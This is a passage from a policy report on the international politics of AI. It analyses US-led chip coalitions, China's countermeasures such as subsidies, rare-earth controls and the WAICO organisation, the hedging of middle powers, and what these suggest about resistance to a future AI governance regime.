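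Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the US-led pact on supply chain security in January. India followed in February, which Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treats as a sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a turbulent year. Ten more signed in June, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the pact's principles in a separate statement.

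Membership requires little of these governments and offers them economic benefits. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions new opportunities for European business as well as secure supply chains. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports that Helberg's list of projects included $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama and an economic zone in the Philippines.

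On 15 November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technology against illicit transfers. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but contains no trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The Bureau released its new rule the same day. Singapore therefore signed a pledge against illicit transfers just as the United States began requiring licences for chips sent there, on the grounds that they might leak, and its membership of the coalition had not given it any say over those controls.

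### China's own chips

China has responded mainly by trying to make its own chips, which is internal balancing. The third phase of the government's chip investment fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. A few months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, so Kessler's figure may have been too low. He also had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Even 600,000 is far fewer than the millions of more powerful chips that Nvidia sells each year. Chinese factories still lack ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government has never allowed their export to China.

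China would have built a chip industry without the controls. It set up its chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before they began, and has long wanted to spend less on imported chips. But in the summer of 2025, when the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. If China had only wanted cheap computing, it would have let companies buy both chips.

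This is close to the evidence of balancing suggested earlier for chip subsidies, but it isn't conclusive, because governments often protect new industries from foreign competition for ordinary economic reasons. The controls probably made China's effort faster and more expensive, and made Chinese companies more willing to buy worse domestic chips.

### How far Chinese models trail

Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The gap between their models is much narrower than this fivefold difference might suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. At the end of 2026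 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones on the market. The leading American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably wider.

How much a seven-month gap matters depends on how AI develops. If progress stays gradual, China is a close follower and has no reason for desperate measures. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, as Forethought thinks possible, a lead of a few months could become decisive. The small gap also suggests that controlling only chips would not keep outsiders far behind. Chinese developers have partly made up for the missing hardware with better algorithms and by renting computers abroad, and the November rule restricts only the renting.

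### Openly released models

Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so anyone can download and run them. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found in 2025 that Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads over the previous year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones.

These releases make the American system less attractive to join. A country that can run a good Chinese model on its own computers has less need for an American one, and the United States cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But companies have commercial reasons to give models away. DeepSeek and Alibaba were little known as AI developers outside China, and free models won them users and goodwill. The American company Meta had also given away its Llama models. Open release is therefore mostly ordinary competition with an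 effect similar to soft balancing. It would look more like deliberate balancing if the Chinese government ordered companies to keep releasing models when they would earn more by selling them.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips also reach China despite the controls. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is of the same order as Huawei's output in 2025, but the wide range makes the comparison rough. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

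Investigators are still looking into other cases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on how American officials handled an investigation into whether Nvidia chips were diverted to China through Singapore.

Smuggling chips for profit is not balancing, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government runs the trade. If the government knowingly let smuggled chips into a military programme, that would count as internal balancing. A regime would find it hard to tell smuggling for profit from balancing, and might punish a government for what its companies had done.

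Renting computers abroad is even harder to classify. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. But Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Many of the companies involved presumably thought they were obeying the law. An AI-enforced regime could easily create the same dispute by classifying business as evasion when outsiders considered it lawful under the old rules.

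### Withholding materials

China's most effective response has been to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking equipment. It refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them, and within weeks some Western car factories were short of magnets. In October it announced much broader controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

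This was soft balancing by economic means, and it worked better than France's opposition at the UN in 2003. China imposed the April licences in response to American tariffs as well as chip controls, so it might well have done the same in a trade war that had nothing to do with AI. But China has shown that it can impose real losses on a coalition without arming against it, and the founders in case A would have to expect this from the start.

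### The Shanghai organisation

China has also founded its own international AI body. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and his premier, Li Qiang, proposed such a body in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them, and reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. According to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said in November that China had ratified the agreement and that WAICO had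 38 founding members.

In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its published aims are for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, and they do not limit anyone's training runs or commit members to defend one another. A headline in the Russian newspaper Izvestia more bluntly called WAICO an AI alliance to counter the West.

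For China, WAICO is soft balancing. It gives Beijing a forum that the United States does not control and a way to respond to Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot set the rules for AI. Gromyko made a similar complaint about the American atomic proposals in 1947. China would probably want a forum like this even if American chips were freely available, because it seeks influence in many international organisations and its companies want customers in poorer countries.

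Most of the other members have joined for the training and the technology. Brazil and Indonesia signed in July and became subject to American chip licensing in November. But the Bureau cited diversion as its reason, and it applied the same licensing to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica.

There is no sign yet of external balancing on the scale that Waltz would predict against an overwhelming power. China and Russia have not publicly pooled their chips or promised to defend each other's data centres. Russia has few chips to contribute, and Chinese companies need all of theirs.

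### States that buy in and states that deal with both sides

The Gulf monarchies have bandwagoned for profit, as Schweller describes. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 had agreed to give up Chinese equipment and investments. The UAE has since secured large supplies of American chips and is building one of the world's biggest data-centre sites with American partners. It would probably have bought the chips anyway, since they are the best available. But commercial motives alone do not explain why it gave up the Chinese ties, which was a condition of American approval.

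Kazakhstan has joined both sides, signing the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, when its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) links the decision to join WAICO to the country's own plans for AI. Neither membership bars Kazakhstan from the other. Joining both is a form of hedging, in which a state keeps ties with two rivals so that it does not depend on either.

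Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies three more capable countries that do something similar. She calls them technological swing states, meaning that they have enough technology to matter to both the United States and China but too little power to impose rules on others.

South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its defence. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, South Korea negotiated waivers so that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep their Chinese factories running. Tran warned that these waivers depended on the American president. The United States withdrew them in August 2025 and later replaced them with permission that the companies must renew each year. South Korea has also set up a growth fund of 100 trillion won, partly to develop its own AI models.

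According to Tran, Singapore aligns selectively. It works with the United States, China and the EU on different subjects and writes testing and auditing rules that companies from all of them can use. India mediates between richer and poorer countries. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, for example, it pushed the discussion of AI away from security and towards development.

Tran does not claim that the three governments planned these strategies, and describes the three-case study as only an initial exploration. Still, it shows that capable middle powers can gain from staying useful to both sides. These gains have limits, since Singapore's reputation for careful regulation did not exempt it from the licence requirement in the November rule. India has moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica and signing the San Francisco Declaration, although it would be a likely leader of the resistance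 in case B.

### A joint project of middle powers

Some researchers want countries outside the United States and China to build frontier AI together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that these countries face a choice between "dependency and weakness". If they use American or Chinese systems, the supplier can take their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they refuse, their economies and armies fall behind. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution gave this worry some support in July 2026, when he criticised an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models and said it "scorches" Washington's hopes of exporting its AI.

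Counting only known supercomputers, the blueprint puts the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These American allies together had about 7 per cent of the American total and a third of the Chinese one. The EU plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would considerably increase allied computing power. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to require a cluster worth about $21 billion by 2028, too much for any one of these countries but not for a group. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

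By the definitions used here, such a project would be a form of external balancing, though without a military alliance. It would also have a commercial purpose, so a government could join for the jobs alone. Abecassis and colleagues compare it to Airbus, which European governments supported because they wanted an aircraft industry as well as independence from American manufacturers. The project is still a proposal by researchers, so it is evidence of what some people in these countries fear, not of what their governments will do.

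The project's weak point is hardware. Most of the chips in the planned European sites would be American designs, so the project would need permission from the United States, whose dominance it was meant to reduce. In case A, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan would be founders of the American-led project and would have little reason to build another. In case B, all four could be outsiders, and the blueprint is close to the coalition that Waltz would expect them to form. MIRI's limit on training runs would forbid the blueprint's project from the start.

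### Shared priorities in international documents

Governments' stated priorities on AI are more alike than their rivalry suggests. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a Cambridge study of 1,041 AI policy documents from nine international bodies, spanning a decade. The article names eight of the bodies: the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers found that the bodies had reached similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers and cooperation on security. They had expected fragmentation along geopolitical lines.

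Regional bodies disagree about methods for governing AI. On transparency, for example, APEC relies on officials to approve AI-assisted decisions, ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures. Turbov argues that these rules can achieve the same result, so governments could cooperate by recognising one another's methods instead of all adopting the same ones.

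This is modestly encouraging for case C, since a nearly universal regime would need some common ground. But governments can easily endorse accountability in a communiqué, and the priorities that Turbov lists do not include a limit on how powerful AI may become. Tanner and colleagues report a less encouraging finding from the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A regime that offered governments safety in return for less capacity would require most of them to give up their stated top priority.

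### Balancing or business

The table classifies the main responses and asks whether each state would have acted the same way for ordinary reasons.

| Response | Classification | Would the state have done it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| China subsidises its own chips and discourages purchases from Nvidia | Internal balancing | The subsidies, yes; turning down available chips, probably not |
| Chinese companies release models openly | Mostly commerce, with the effect of soft balancing | Probably |
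| China restricts rare earths | Soft balancing | Possibly, because of American tariffs |
| China founds WAICO | Soft balancing | Probably, though perhaps later |
| Gulf monarchies give up Chinese ties for American chips | Bandwagoning | They would have bought the chips but kept the ties |
| Singapore accepts the licence requirement | Accommodation | No |
| Kazakhstan joins both organisations | Hedging | Yes, since both offer benefits |
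| South Korea seeks waivers and funds its own models | Accommodation, with some internal balancing | The funding, probably; the waivers, no |
| Middle powers build a joint model (proposed) | External balancing | Only if it made commercial sense |

Only China is clearly balancing, using the methods Paul and Blagden would expect from a state that is worried but not yet in danger. Smaller states mostly give way or take what both sides offer, as Walt and Schweller would expect. Most responses also have a commercial explanation, so counting every chip subsidy or free model as resistance would greatly exaggerate the opposition.

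### Denying chips and disabling projects

Current controls are far milder than enforcement by an AI regime would be. The United States blocks sales of certain chips to China, but it does not shut down China's existing clusters or cap the size of the models that Chinese companies train. China has responded to these controls with subsidies and a new international organisation, but it might respond quite differently to an attack on its data centres.

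No state has a decisive lead yet either, and the models of preventive war predict that a state will wait if it expects to stay only a few months behind. China's restraint since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in case A once superintelligence seemed close.

Smaller states such as Kazakhstan and South Korea could not keep hedging in case B, because they can deal with both sides only while there are two. The Pax Silica declaration does not call for inspections of data centres, so its 25 signatures do not show that those governments would accept them.

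In 2025 American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, so that officials could find smuggled ones. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden controls for tracking it or switching it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. They may have wanted a pretext to help Huawei, but the suspicion alone gave them a reason to reject hardware that their own companies wanted. If a regime announced that it could switch off chips remotely, it would have to expect China, and any other country able to find a substitute, to start replacing those chips before it had switched any off.
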